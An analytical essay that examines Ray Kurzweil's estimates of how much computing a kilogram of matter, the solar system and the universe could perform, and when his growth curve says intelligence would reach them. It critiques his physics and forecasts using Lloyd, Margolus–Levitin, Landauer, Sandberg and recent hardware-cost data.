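# Kurzweil's Estimates of How Much Matter Can Compute and When Intelligence Would Fill the Universe

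## What Kurzweil claimed and the growth curve behind it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer. He built early machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, but most people know him for forecasting a "Singularity", a moment around 2045 when machine intelligence so far exceeds human intelligence that life changes beyond recognition. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also contains a much longer-range forecast. Kurzweil estimated how much computing a kilogram of matter could do under the known laws of physics, scaled the estimate up to the solar system and the universe, and used a curve of technological growth to predict when computing would reach each level. He relied on the physics of Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 2000 had calculated the limits of an imagined one-kilogram computer, the "ultimate laptop".

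Kurzweil measures speed in calculations per second (cps). The figures are given in powers of ten. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^42 is a 1 followed by 42 zeros, and 10^50 is a hundred million times as large.

| Matter used | Top speed (cps) | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram, "cold" (ordinary atoms giving off little heat) | 10^42 | $1,000 buys it by 2080 |
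| One kilogram, "hot" (the whole mass available as energy) | about 10^50 | No date; he expects engineers to come very close eventually |
| The solar system | 10^70 to 10^80 | Early in the twenty-second century |
| The universe | about 10^90 | Before 2200 if there is a way round the speed of light; otherwise billions of years |

Kurzweil is more confident in some of these claims than in others. He presents the solar-system date as a projection from his curve. He calls getting around the speed of light speculative, whether through wormholes or by changing light's speed, and says repeatedly that his forecasts for this century do not depend on it. He makes the same reservation about computers with parts smaller than atoms. If he had to bet, though, he would bet on somebody finding a way around the speed of light within a couple of hundred years. With or without faster-than-light travel, he expects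 the growth to reach a limit in the twenty-second century.

### The brain as a yardstick

Kurzweil compares these speeds with that of the human brain, which he estimates by scaling up from small regions that engineers have imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to match each detection. That makes 10^9 instructions per second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so the estimate for the whole brain is about 10^14. An estimate based on how the brain locates sounds also came to about 10^14, and one based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum came to 10^15. Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 cps to be safe.

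That is the computation needed to reproduce what the brain does. Kurzweil thinks copying a particular person might require simulating every connection in detail. He puts this at 10^19 cps, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, about 10^2 signals a second per connection, and 10^3 calculations per signal. With the population rounded to 10^10, all human brains together come to 10^26 cps on the lower estimate and 10^29 on the higher.

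These extrapolations assume that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per gram or per neuron as the parts already imitated, which nobody has shown. An error in this assumption would hardly affect the cosmic claims. Kurzweil calculates that a thousandfold underestimate would delay the Singularity by about eight years, and his estimate of the universe's computing capacity is 10⁷⁴ times his estimate for a brain.

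### From six epochs to a date for the universe

Kurzweil divides history into six epochs according to where information resides, ending with a universe-sized computer. Information resides first in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth epoch, which opens with the Singularity, human and machine intelligence merge. In the sixth, when "the universe wakes up," intelligence spreads outward from Earth and rearranges matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows. Kurzweil calls that state saturation.

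Kurzweil had earlier conjectured, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), that intelligence would prove stronger than the impersonal forces of cosmology and that the fate of the universe was "a decision yet to be made", but he gave no date. In 2001 he wrote only that the limits of matter and energy would become an issue "within a couple of centuries".

A year later, in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2002) estimated that intelligence would take 300 years to fill the universe. Computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold per decade, so thirty decades would multiply it by 10^90, and Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold 10^90 bits. This compares a growth factor with an amount of storage, which are different quantities. The slip, if it is one, makes his estimate too long, because the world of 2002 already had far more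 than one calculation per second to multiply. He called the 300 years a conjecture because it required a way around the speed of light.

By 2005 Kurzweil had reduced his estimate of the time until intelligence would fill the universe to less than 200 years. He kept the same condition about light but let the growth rate rise instead of holding it constant at a thousandfold per decade.

### The law of accelerating returns

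The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's thesis that information technology improves exponentially, because each generation of tools helps build the next, and that the rate of growth also increases. It is broader than Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines across the twentieth century and found five technologies taking over from one another: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years early in the century to two in the middle and one at the end.

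*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the book's appendix, supplies a derivation. Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Next he lets spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, as e^(ct), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. The solution has the form

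W = W₀ · exp(k · e^(ct))

where k and c are constants. The exponent is itself an exponential, hence "double exponential".

Kurzweil's own data show a problem with this derivation. In the model, the yearly percentage growth of V is proportional to N. He reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew 18 percent a year from 1958 to 2002, a more than thousandfold increase. If revenue is a fair stand-in for N, the growth rate of computing should also have risen more than a thousandfold, but by his account it roughly tripled over the whole century. The derivation describes a plausible kind of feedback, but it does not produce the curve he uses. That curve is a fit to the historical points, and only that fit supports extending it beyond them.

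The fitted formula appears in readable form in an essay, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. With S as the cps that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the curve gives 10^-5 calculations per second, or about one a day. The implied doubling time is about four years in 1900, fifteen months in 2000, eleven months in 2025 and four months in 2100. Most of the far-off dates depend on that last stretch, where the curve is steepest and there is no data to check it against.

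From this curve come the milestones for $1,000 of computing:

- **10^16 cps, one human brain:** 2025 on the book's chart, about 2023 in the appendix, and around 2020 if one allows for specialised chips and idle computers on the Internet.
- **10^26 cps, all human brains:** the mid-2040s in the main text, 2049 in the appendix.
- **10^42 cps, the one-kilogram cold computer:** 2080.
- **10^60 cps:** 2100.

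According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil bases his date for the Singularity on the second of these milestones. He expects the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation, or 10^9 times $1,000. If $1,000 buys 10^26 cps in the mid-2040s, a single year's spending would add 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered that change profound enough to call it the Singularity.

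The same trillion dollars in 2100 buys 10^69 cps, close to the bottom of his range for the solar system. At that price, $1,000 buys 10^60 cps. By Kurzweil's own physics, even a hot computer manages only about 10^50 cps per kilogram, so the $1,000 would have to buy at least 10^10 kilograms (ten million tonnes) of matter, all computing at the ultimate limit. The formula reaches 10^50 cps per $1,000 around 2090. After that, better design cannot sustain the curve, and matter itself has to become almost free. Kurzweil's answer is self-replicating machines that turn raw matter into computers without human labour. But that is a separate forecast about manufacturing, and the record of calculators and chips since 1900 is no evidence for it.

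### The record so far

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by 2023, a date that has now passed. Checking this forecast requires care with units. Manufacturers rate chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kurzweil treats each operation as one calculation. For example, he converted a planned IBM supercomputer's million gigaflops directly into 10^15 calculations per second (cps). But at the physical limits he counts each change of state in a single bit as a calculation, and one multiplication takes a great many of those. The difference may be three or four powers of ten, which matters a lot when checking the 2023 forecast but very little in a projection that reaches 10^90.

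Measured performance per dollar also depends on numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) rates graphics chips on 32-bit numbers, which have about seven digits of precision, and counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling. AI work mostly uses less precise numbers, on which the chips run faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts bit-operations instead. It estimates that AI chips bought in early 2023 delivered about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, and those bought at the end of 2025 about 1.4 × 10^12.

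The latest figure for $1,000 is 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. Even if we generously count each of these as a calculation, Kurzweil's 10^16 is seven times too high. If we count each 16-bit operation as one calculation, equal to sixteen bit-operations, which is closer to how he treats FLOP/s, $1,000 buys just under 10^14 calculations per second and his figure is more than a hundred times too high. Specialised hardware doesn't justify a further allowance. The latest figure is already for specialised chips, and Kurzweil said in 2001 that for his curve from 2000 onward he had already assumed neural-network calculations at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones.

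The growth rate in Kurzweil's formula looks too high, and over a century that matters more than a miss of one or two powers of ten. The formula requires growth of about 118 percent in 2025 and more each year after, while Epoch AI's trend is about 49 percent a year, with a range from 36 to 66 percent. At Epoch AI's measured rate, a tenfold gain takes about six years, compared with the three that the formula requires.

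Older data do not show a steady acceleration either. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 figures AI Impacts summarises, found that growth in instructions per second per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to tenfold every 3.5 years. Kurzweil was looking at roughly this faster growth when he wrote. But AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to make the same gain. I would not combine these series into one trend because they cover different machines and units, but growth that alternately slows and speeds up is not double exponential.

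If growth held steady at 49 percent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^42 bit-operations per second around 2180, a century after Kurzweil's date. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* gives an upper limit of 10^19 operations per second for 2045, whereas Kurzweil's figure is 10^26.

Kurzweil has a better record with the largest machines. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 cps early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. His defenders can also point to software. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, much faster than the price of hardware. This supports his claim that machine intelligence is arriving quickly, but it doesn't support the dates in the table, which are based on raw operations, unless smarter machines also speed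 up hardware progress. Kurzweil expects they will, but this effect hasn't yet appeared in chip prices.

### What he says now

In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date for the Singularity and the six epochs, which still end with intelligence spreading through the universe. He also still emphasizes computing per dollar, although *Halfway to the Singularity* criticizes him for no longer giving numerical forecasts of it.

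Kurzweil's working estimate for the brain is now about 10^14 operations per second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure. In recent talks he credits a Google machine with 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. That falls short of the old estimate by a factor of nearly eighty but meets the new one roughly on schedule. The revision may well be right, since two of his three original estimates came out at 10^14 before he rounded up. But the prediction succeeds only because he lowered the target, which adds no support for the growth curve he uses to predict when intelligence would fill the solar system and the universe.

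## The most that a kilogram of matter can compute

Kurzweil's dates come from his growth curve, but physics limits that growth. He gives two figures for what a kilogram of matter can compute. The figure for a hot computer, 10^50 calculations per second (cps), comes from Lloyd. The figure for a cold one, 10^42 cps, is a hundred times Lloyd's limit for the same kind of machine.

### From energy to operations per second

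In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd used the constants of nature to work out how fast a one-litre "ultimate laptop" could run. He counts elementary logical operations, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Each flip takes the laptop to an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the state before it. The speed limit therefore depends on how quickly a system can move from one state to an orthogonal one.

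Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, had already found the answer. Quantum theory describes a system as a combination of components with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The components start in step, and the system reaches an orthogonal state once they have drifted so far out of step that they cancel. With little energy, the drift is slow. If component n has weight p_n and lies E_n above the system's lowest possible energy, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

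S(t) = Σ p_n · e^(−2πi · E_n · t/h)

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The proof applies the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to each term. With E as the average energy, this gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When the system reaches an orthogonal state, S is zero, so its real and imaginary parts are both zero and t must be at least h/(4E). A system with average energy E can therefore flip at most 4E/h times a second. Lloyd writes this limit as 2E/(πħ), where ħ is h divided by 2π.

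Lloyd calculated the limit using all the energy in one kilogram of matter, which is 9.0 × 10^16 joules by E = mc². With that energy, a computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Spreading the energy over more logic gates makes each gate slower in proportion, so the total rate doesn't depend on the design.

Kurzweil gives the formula as pi times energy divided by Planck's constant, but the pi should be a 4. This error lowers the result to 4.3 × 10^50, about a fifth below Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50. Kurzweil's note also rounds the energy up to 10^17 joules, which raises the result to 4.8 × 10^50, and he reports "about 5 × 10^50". Both roundings bring the answer closer to Lloyd's, which hides the error. He may have confused the two versions of Planck's constant, h and ħ. A news report by Johnson (2000) also explains Lloyd's calculation with pi and "Planck's constant" and doesn't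 mention that there are two versions.

The rate 4E/h applies to a system that alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long sequence of states, all different, can reach only half that rate, 2E/h, or 2.7 × 10^50 state changes per second for the kilogram. The difference does not affect Kurzweil's argument.

Lloyd points out that the quantum computers of the 1990s already reached this limit, flipping their few bits as fast as the theorem permits for the tiny energies involved. A normal laptop falls so far short because nearly all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and because it uses billions of electrons to hold one bit.

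### Memory, and what compression does

A memory of N bits needs 2^N distinct states. Entropy measures how many states a system has available, so the largest possible memory is the largest possible entropy, converted into bits. Lloyd calculated it by treating the litre as a box of radiation carrying all the kilogram's energy, a method he borrowed from cosmologists who study the early universe. The radiation has a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and can store 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd likens the result to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". Including other kinds of particle would raise the number of bits slightly, and even 10,000 times as many kinds would only multiply it by ten.

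Each bit in the laptop flips more than 10^19 times a second. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross its one-litre volume, and in that time a bit flips roughly ten billion times. The laptop therefore suits problems that split into many independent parts, but does badly on calculations in which each step must wait for a result from the far side.

Shrinking the computer shortens the time a signal takes to cross it. Lloyd considered the extreme case, a one-kilogram black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, where a signal gets round the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip. The total speed is still 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, because the limit on speed depends on the system's energy and not its size. Memory drops to 3.8 × 10^16 bits. The hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, and the user would have to read the answer from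 the radiation it gave off.

Nobody knows how to do that, and in 2000 physicists had not settled whether the radiation carries the information at all. Lloyd (2001) mentions a bet on the question in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, a talk published by Edge. The bet was between the physicists Stephen Hawking, who thought it did not, and John Preskill, who thought it did. Hawking conceded in 2004, though physicists still have no agreed theory of how the information gets out.

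### The cold computer and the factor of 100

Lloyd also estimated how much a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute without exploding. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus holds one bit, and electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons flip each bit 10^15 times a second, the total is 10^40 operations per second. Kurzweil uses the same rate but assumes 10^27 bits, which gives 10^42 operations per second.

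Kurzweil bases his larger memory estimate on an experiment at the University of Oklahoma. Khitrin, Ermakov and Fung, in *NMR molecular photography*, used a liquid crystal whose molecules each contain 19 hydrogen nuclei. Each nucleus is a single proton that behaves like a tiny magnet with two basic states. They stored a 32-by-32-dot picture, or 1,024 bits, using a radio pulse with 1,024 frequencies, each switched on or off. They then recovered the picture as a stack of spectra. The Kurzweil Library's *Digital image stored in single molecule* (2002) reported this as storage in one molecule, and Kurzweil's book repeats the claim. He divides 1,024 bits by 19 atoms to get "at least fifty bits" per atom.

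*Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Quantum Computing Using Liquid Crystal Solvents* explains that magnetic resonance of this kind works on large numbers of molecules at once. The equipment records their combined signal, so the bits were not in one molecule in the sense Kurzweil needs. A gram of the Oklahoma liquid crystal contains about 2 × 10^21 molecules, each a copy of the same 19-proton system.

Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can retrieve more than n bits from a single copy of n two-state quantum systems, however complicated their joint state. For 19 protons the limit is 19 bits, or one per nucleus, which is what Lloyd assumed. The Oklahoma team could go beyond this because a cluster of spins has a huge number of possible transitions. Khitrin, Ermakov and Fung give a formula for that number in *Cluster of Dipolar Coupled Spins as a Quantum Memory Storage*, and it comes to more than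 10^10 for 19 spins. An experimenter can measure the average strength of many transitions with a vast number of copies, but not with one molecule.

Kurzweil could reply that Holevo's bound for the protons covers only their spins, and that an atom has other properties that could store information, such as its position and the states of its electrons. He cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that a hydrogen atom could store four million bits. But using more states takes more energy. The theorem behind Lloyd's limit implies that a machine performing 10^42 operations per second needs at least 1.7 × 10^8 joules above its lowest energy state. That is about forty times what a kilogram of TNT releases, and roughly five times what it takes to pull a kilogram of quartz apart into single atoms. Ordinary solid matter can't hold that much. Lloyd's 10^40 operations per second would need a hundredth of that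 energy, which chemical bonds can store.

Kurzweil's memory figure also looks too high. He credits a one-kilogram rock with "at least" 10^27 bits. Standard chemical tables give a kilogram of quartz at room temperature an entropy of about 690 joules per kelvin, which is 7 × 10^25 bits by Lloyd's conversion. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil justifies 10^27 by assuming one bit per atom, but that would give 10^25.

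So 10^40 is the better upper limit for a cold computer. The correction barely changes Kurzweil's timetable, because on his growth curve, computing power at that stage grows by a factor of 100 in only about three years. Both numbers are far above what any actual design would achieve. The most detailed design Kurzweil cites is a mechanical computer of sliding nanoscale rods by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It would reach 10^21 cps per cubic centimetre, or 10^24 per litre.

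### Heat and errors

A cold computer has to avoid erasing information. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A machine that performed 10^42 operations per second and erased one bit in each would give off more than ten thousand times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth.

Reversible computing can avoid most of the heat that comes from losing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. Losing the information about which one it was produces heat. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and returns three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the first two, which are still available. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible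 steps like this can carry out any computation. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them. Copying out the answer produces some heat, but for a long calculation the amount is small.

Errors are a harder problem, because correcting one erases the information about what went wrong, and erasure releases heat. Kurzweil acknowledges this and gives one error in 10^10 operations as an example, but he doesn't calculate the heat. At 10^42 operations per second and room temperature, a machine the size of a laptop would give off about 300 gigawatts. Keeping that to 100 watts would require fewer than one error in 3 × 10^19 operations. Kurzweil points to the atoms in a rock, which are constantly active without making the rock hot, but their activity doesn't have to produce a correct answer, so there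 are no errors to correct.

Lloyd assumed that the hot computer gets rid of faulty bits by radiating them from its surface. It can then tolerate no more than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's output and enough to replace its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that the machine would have to run below the maximum speed. (His text gives the surface as 0.01 square metres, one face of a litre cube, but his wattage matches all six faces. The conclusion holds for either area.)

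Kurzweil nevertheless expects engineers to get "very close to the ultimate limits". He argues that a civilisation with 10^42 cps per kilogram will use its intelligence to reach 10^43, then 10^44, and so on, rather than starting from 10^50 and working down. Progress may happen that way, but this doesn't explain how the heat would be removed. Lloyd thought "packaging issues alone" made the full memory limit unlikely, even before considering stability and control, and he left open whether anyone could compute under such conditions. He was assessing his own thought experiment, five years before Kurzweil's book. The replies to Lloyd's talk that Edge published, including those from the physicists Philip Anderson and Lee Smolin, also concern Lloyd and predate the book.

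### Whether energy limits speed at all

Lloyd's derivation assumes that each operation takes the computer to a new orthogonal state. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, explicitly make the same assumption. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, treats the resulting rate of 4E/h as one of three limits that ingenuity can never overcome.

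*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan 2017) gives a counterexample. Its theoretical computer has a set of bits for the data and a row of clock bits along which a single marker travels. Each time the marker moves one place, the computer applies the next logic gate. If the marker were always in one definite place, every step would produce a new orthogonal state, and the theorem would limit the computer's speed. Jordan instead spreads the marker into a quantum wave as wide as the whole program of G gates. Moving this wave one place barely changes it, so the states before and after a gate overlap almost completely. Idle steps at both ends of the row let the whole wave start before the first gate and finish after the last. The computer carries out all G gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states.

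A wide wave also has very little energy, so the ratio of speed to energy grows with G without limit. The Margolus–Levitin theorem remains true, but the assumption that one operation requires one new orthogonal state fails. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017) makes a related point with a much smaller example, in which a single quantum bit solves a problem sooner than the limit allows for classical hardware that stores information in distinguishable states.

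If the interactions between bits stay at a fixed strength, Jordan's designs need less and less energy but don't run faster and faster. Making them run ever faster at constant energy would take ever stronger interactions, and he left open whether some other design could avoid that. He also didn't know whether such a computer could be made to withstand noise. He told NIST, in *Quantum Computers May Have Higher 'Speed Limits' Than Thought*, that more solid limits would come from how densely a computer can pack information and from the speed of light.

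A rough calculation along those lines gives almost the same number as before. Lloyd's 2 × 10^31 bits in a litre would be about 4 × 10^-12 metres apart, and light crosses that gap in about 10^-20 seconds. If each bit can interact with a neighbour once in that time, the total is around 10^51 operations per second. Compressing the machine brings the bits closer together but leaves room for fewer of them, and in Lloyd's formula the two effects cancel. The calculation still relies on Lloyd's memory limit, which depends on energy in a different way that Jordan doesn't dispute. Jordan's objection therefore invalidates Lloyd's proof but probably doesn't change his order of magnitude. The objection is to an assumption made by Lloyd and others, and it applies to Kurzweil only because he borrowed Lloyd's figure.

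### Computing with parts smaller than atoms

Kurzweil suggests that future engineers might compute with subatomic particles, which he calls picotechnology or femtotechnology depending on the scale. In an exchange printed in the book, Drexler objects that the known stable particles can't form structures that small except under the pressures inside a collapsed star, where they would form a solid lump, like metal but a million times denser. He would change his mind if there were a stable particle similar to the electron but a hundred times heavier, but physicists know of none. Kurzweil replies that accelerators already manipulate subatomic particles. Drexler responds that accelerators produce debris, "not machines or circuits".

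Drexler's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, and Kurzweil concedes that the conceptual problems are unsolved. Kurzweil is also wrong to present picotechnology as a way past both of his limits, because only the cold limit is based on computing with atoms. The hot limit depends only on energy, and Lloyd told Johnson that it would be the same for vacuum tubes, quarks or superstrings. Smaller parts might help a machine approach 10^50, but they wouldn't raise the limit.

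### Rocks, bit flips and brains

Kurzweil introduces the cold computer by claiming that an ordinary rock already performs 10^42 calculations per second, though not in any useful order. Some physicists would accept the general idea, and *Energy as Computing* proposes treating a system's energy as the rate of raw computing inside it. But his number is too high. Margolus and Levitin note that an isolated atom in a state of definite energy never reaches an orthogonal state, and most of the electrons in a cold rock are in their lowest state, where nothing changes. Only the heat energy above that counts, which is about 1.2 × 10^5 joules for a kilogram of quartz at room temperature. The theorem then allows at most 7 × 10^38 changes of state per second, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

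Kurzweil doesn't claim that a rock's activity is useful, and he estimates that dropping a stone to time its fall amounts to perhaps one useful calculation per second. His argument only requires that engineers could organise the same matter to do more useful computation. Lloyd gives him some support, since nearly any quantum system with suitable interactions can in principle run any program. But someone would have to be able to control those interactions, and a rock's activity is no evidence that anyone could.

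The mismatch between bit flips and ordinary calculations also affects Kurzweil's comparison of these machines with brains. He says the ultimate laptop equals five trillion trillion human civilisations, which he gets by dividing 5 × 10^50, a count of bit flips, by 10^26 cps for all human brains, a count of whole calculations. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about a thousand one-bit products and nearly as many one-bit additions, which together require several thousand elementary operations.

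The comparison therefore overstates the gap by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion still holds. Even with Lloyd's lower figure of 10^40 and ten thousand bit operations per calculation, a kilogram of cold matter could do ten billion times as much computing as all human brains together, if anyone could build the machine and keep its errors rare enough.

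## From the solar system to the universe

Kurzweil estimates the solar system's computing capacity by multiplying its mass by the capacity of one kilogram of matter. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun. At the hot computer's 10^50 cps per kilogram, its capacity would be about 10^80 cps, which he calls a crude upper bound. In a less extreme case, he assumes that only one twentieth of 1 percent of the mass, or 10^27 kilograms, is used for computing. This gives 10^69 cps for cold computing and 10^77 cps for hot computing.

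One twentieth of 1 percent of the solar system's mass is about half the mass of Jupiter. Kurzweil estimates that everything outside the Sun other than hydrogen and helium has a mass of 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms, a sixth of what he needs. The builders would have to mine the Sun or find a way to make cold computers out of hydrogen and helium. At Lloyd's cold limit of 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, 10^69 cps would take 10^29 kilograms, which is fifty times the mass of Jupiter or a twentieth of the mass of the Sun.

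The hot version has the heat problem. By Lloyd's estimate, each kilogram running at full speed needs slightly more power than the Sun puts out, so machines with half the mass of Jupiter would need the output of about 10^27 Suns.

### Zeus and Uranos

Kurzweil also cites two designs from a 1999 paper by Anders Sandberg, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. The abstract, which Hanson (1999) posted in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, lists density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication as the physical constraints on very powerful computers. Multiplying a per-kilogram limit by a mass does not account for the last three.

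Zeus is a ball of diamond-like carbon with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Uranos spreads about a tenth as much material in shells around the Sun.

| Machine | Mass (kg) | Speed (cps) | cps per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's solar system, hot | 2 × 10^30 | 10^80 | 10^50 |
| 0.05 percent of it, hot | 10^27 | 10^77 | 10^50 |
| 0.05 percent of it, cold | 10^27 | 10^69 | 10^42 |
| Zeus | 10^25 | 10^61 | 10^36 |
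| Uranos | 10^24 | 10^51 | 10^27 |

Per kilogram, Zeus is a million times slower than Kurzweil's cold computer, mostly because almost all of its mass is wiring. Zeus is a ball 9,000 kilometres in radius. Sandberg puts its processors and memory in an outer layer 1.35 kilometres thick, and the rest is almost entirely optical links between parts of that layer. The outer layer has only about 1/2,200 of the mass, so each kilogram in it must run at about 2 × 10^39 cps, which is within a factor of five of Lloyd's limit for cold matter. Kurzweil's figure for cold matter is 100 times Lloyd's, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

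Zeus's peak speed is therefore close to the most its working parts could do, and heat makes it doubtful that Zeus could reach even that. Kurzweil reports that the design allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second, mainly to correct errors from cosmic rays and quantum effects. If every calculation erased a bit, Zeus could do no more than 2.6 × 10^32 calculations per second (cps). To reach 10^61 cps, it would have to compute reversibly, doing about 4 × 10^28 calculations for each bit it erased. At Kurzweil's example rate of one error in 10^10 operations, with one erasure per error, all of Zeus could do 2.6 × 10^42 cps, roughly what he expects from a single kilogram.

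Kurzweil doesn't explain why the allowance is so small. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), a joule of energy at room temperature is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations. At that limit, Zeus's erasures would give off about 740 gigawatts, less than a milliwatt for each square metre of its surface. A surface at room temperature can radiate several hundred watts per square metre. Perhaps real erasures use far more energy than the minimum, or other parts of the machine produce most of the heat. But even if all the heat Zeus could radiate came from erasures that used the minimum energy, it could perform only one erasure for every 6 × 10^22 calculations.

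Heat is also why a per-kilogram limit doesn't carry over to larger machines. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives scaling rules for reversible computers, which waste less energy per step when they run more slowly. By his rules, slowing the clock tenfold cuts the heat from each cubic metre a hundredfold, so the machine can be a hundred times wider. It has a million times the volume and does 100,000 times as much computing in total, but each kilogram does only a tenth as much as before.

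Larger computers also have longer signal delays. A signal takes 2R/c to cross a ball of radius R, where c is the speed of light, and *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average time between two random points as 36R/(35c). A signal would take 60 milliseconds to cross Zeus and 31 milliseconds to travel between two random points on average, similar to the delays in a human brain. But neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while each of Zeus's 5 × 10^37 nodes would do more than 10^21 calculations in the time an average message takes to arrive. In a shell the size of the Earth's orbit, a signal would take nearly 17 minutes to reach the far side. Like the ultimate laptop, such machines suit work that can be split into many separate tasks.

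### Matrioshka brains

Uranos is an example of what the computer scientist Robert Bradbury called a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. The idea builds on the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 proposal that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with shells to collect the light. In Bradbury's version the shells are computers, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The mailing-list post *M-Brains trump J-Brains* explains that this has an advantage over packing the same computers into planet-like balls, because heat flows outward to the slower layers instead of warming every neighbour. The post estimates that a Matrioshka brain would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of the human population. With Kurzweil's lower figure of 10^26 cps for all human brains, that is only 10^41 to 10^42 cps.

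Comparing these estimates with the energy in sunlight makes the difference between them clearer. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough at room temperature for 1.4 × 10^47 bit erasures per second. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so nesting the shells, with the outermost nearly as cold as empty space, could raise the total about a hundredfold without any additional energy. To reach 10^51 cps, Uranos needs some 7,000 calculations per erasure at room temperature, which is far beyond present machines but a tiny fraction of what Zeus needs. Kurzweil's cold solar system, at 10^69 cps, would need about 7 × 10^21 on the same sunlight.

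Kurzweil's storage figure for Uranos, 10^52 bits, is probably a mistake, either his or Sandberg's. It would require about 200 bits per atom if the machine is mostly carbon. It is also ten times what even Kurzweil's own generous estimate for cold matter would allow.

Sandberg now seems to prefer shells to balls. He told StatNano (2024) that a planet-sized computer would collapse under its own weight because molecular bonds have limited strength, and that a swarm of separate nodes would be stronger and could collect sunlight more easily.

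After describing both designs, Kurzweil returns to a range of 10^70 to 10^80 cps for the solar system, but the designs don't support it. Turning all 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of heavier material outside the Sun into copies of Zeus would give about 2 × 10^62 cps, even if every copy reached its peak.

### The capacity of the universe

Kurzweil puts the computing capacity of the universe at 10^90 cps and credits Lloyd. He describes working out the universe's total energy from the density of matter, about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre, and dividing it by Planck's constant. He also says the universe contains about 10^80 particles.

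This recipe gives a figure far higher than 10^90. A hydrogen atom weighs 1.7 × 10^-27 kilograms, so 10^80 of them weigh about 10^53 kilograms. At 10^50 cps per kilogram, the total is 10^103 cps. Kurzweil's solar-system figure also implies a total above 10^90. If one solar system can reach 10^80 cps, ten billion of them can reach 10^90, and he estimates that the Milky Way alone has around 100 billion stars.

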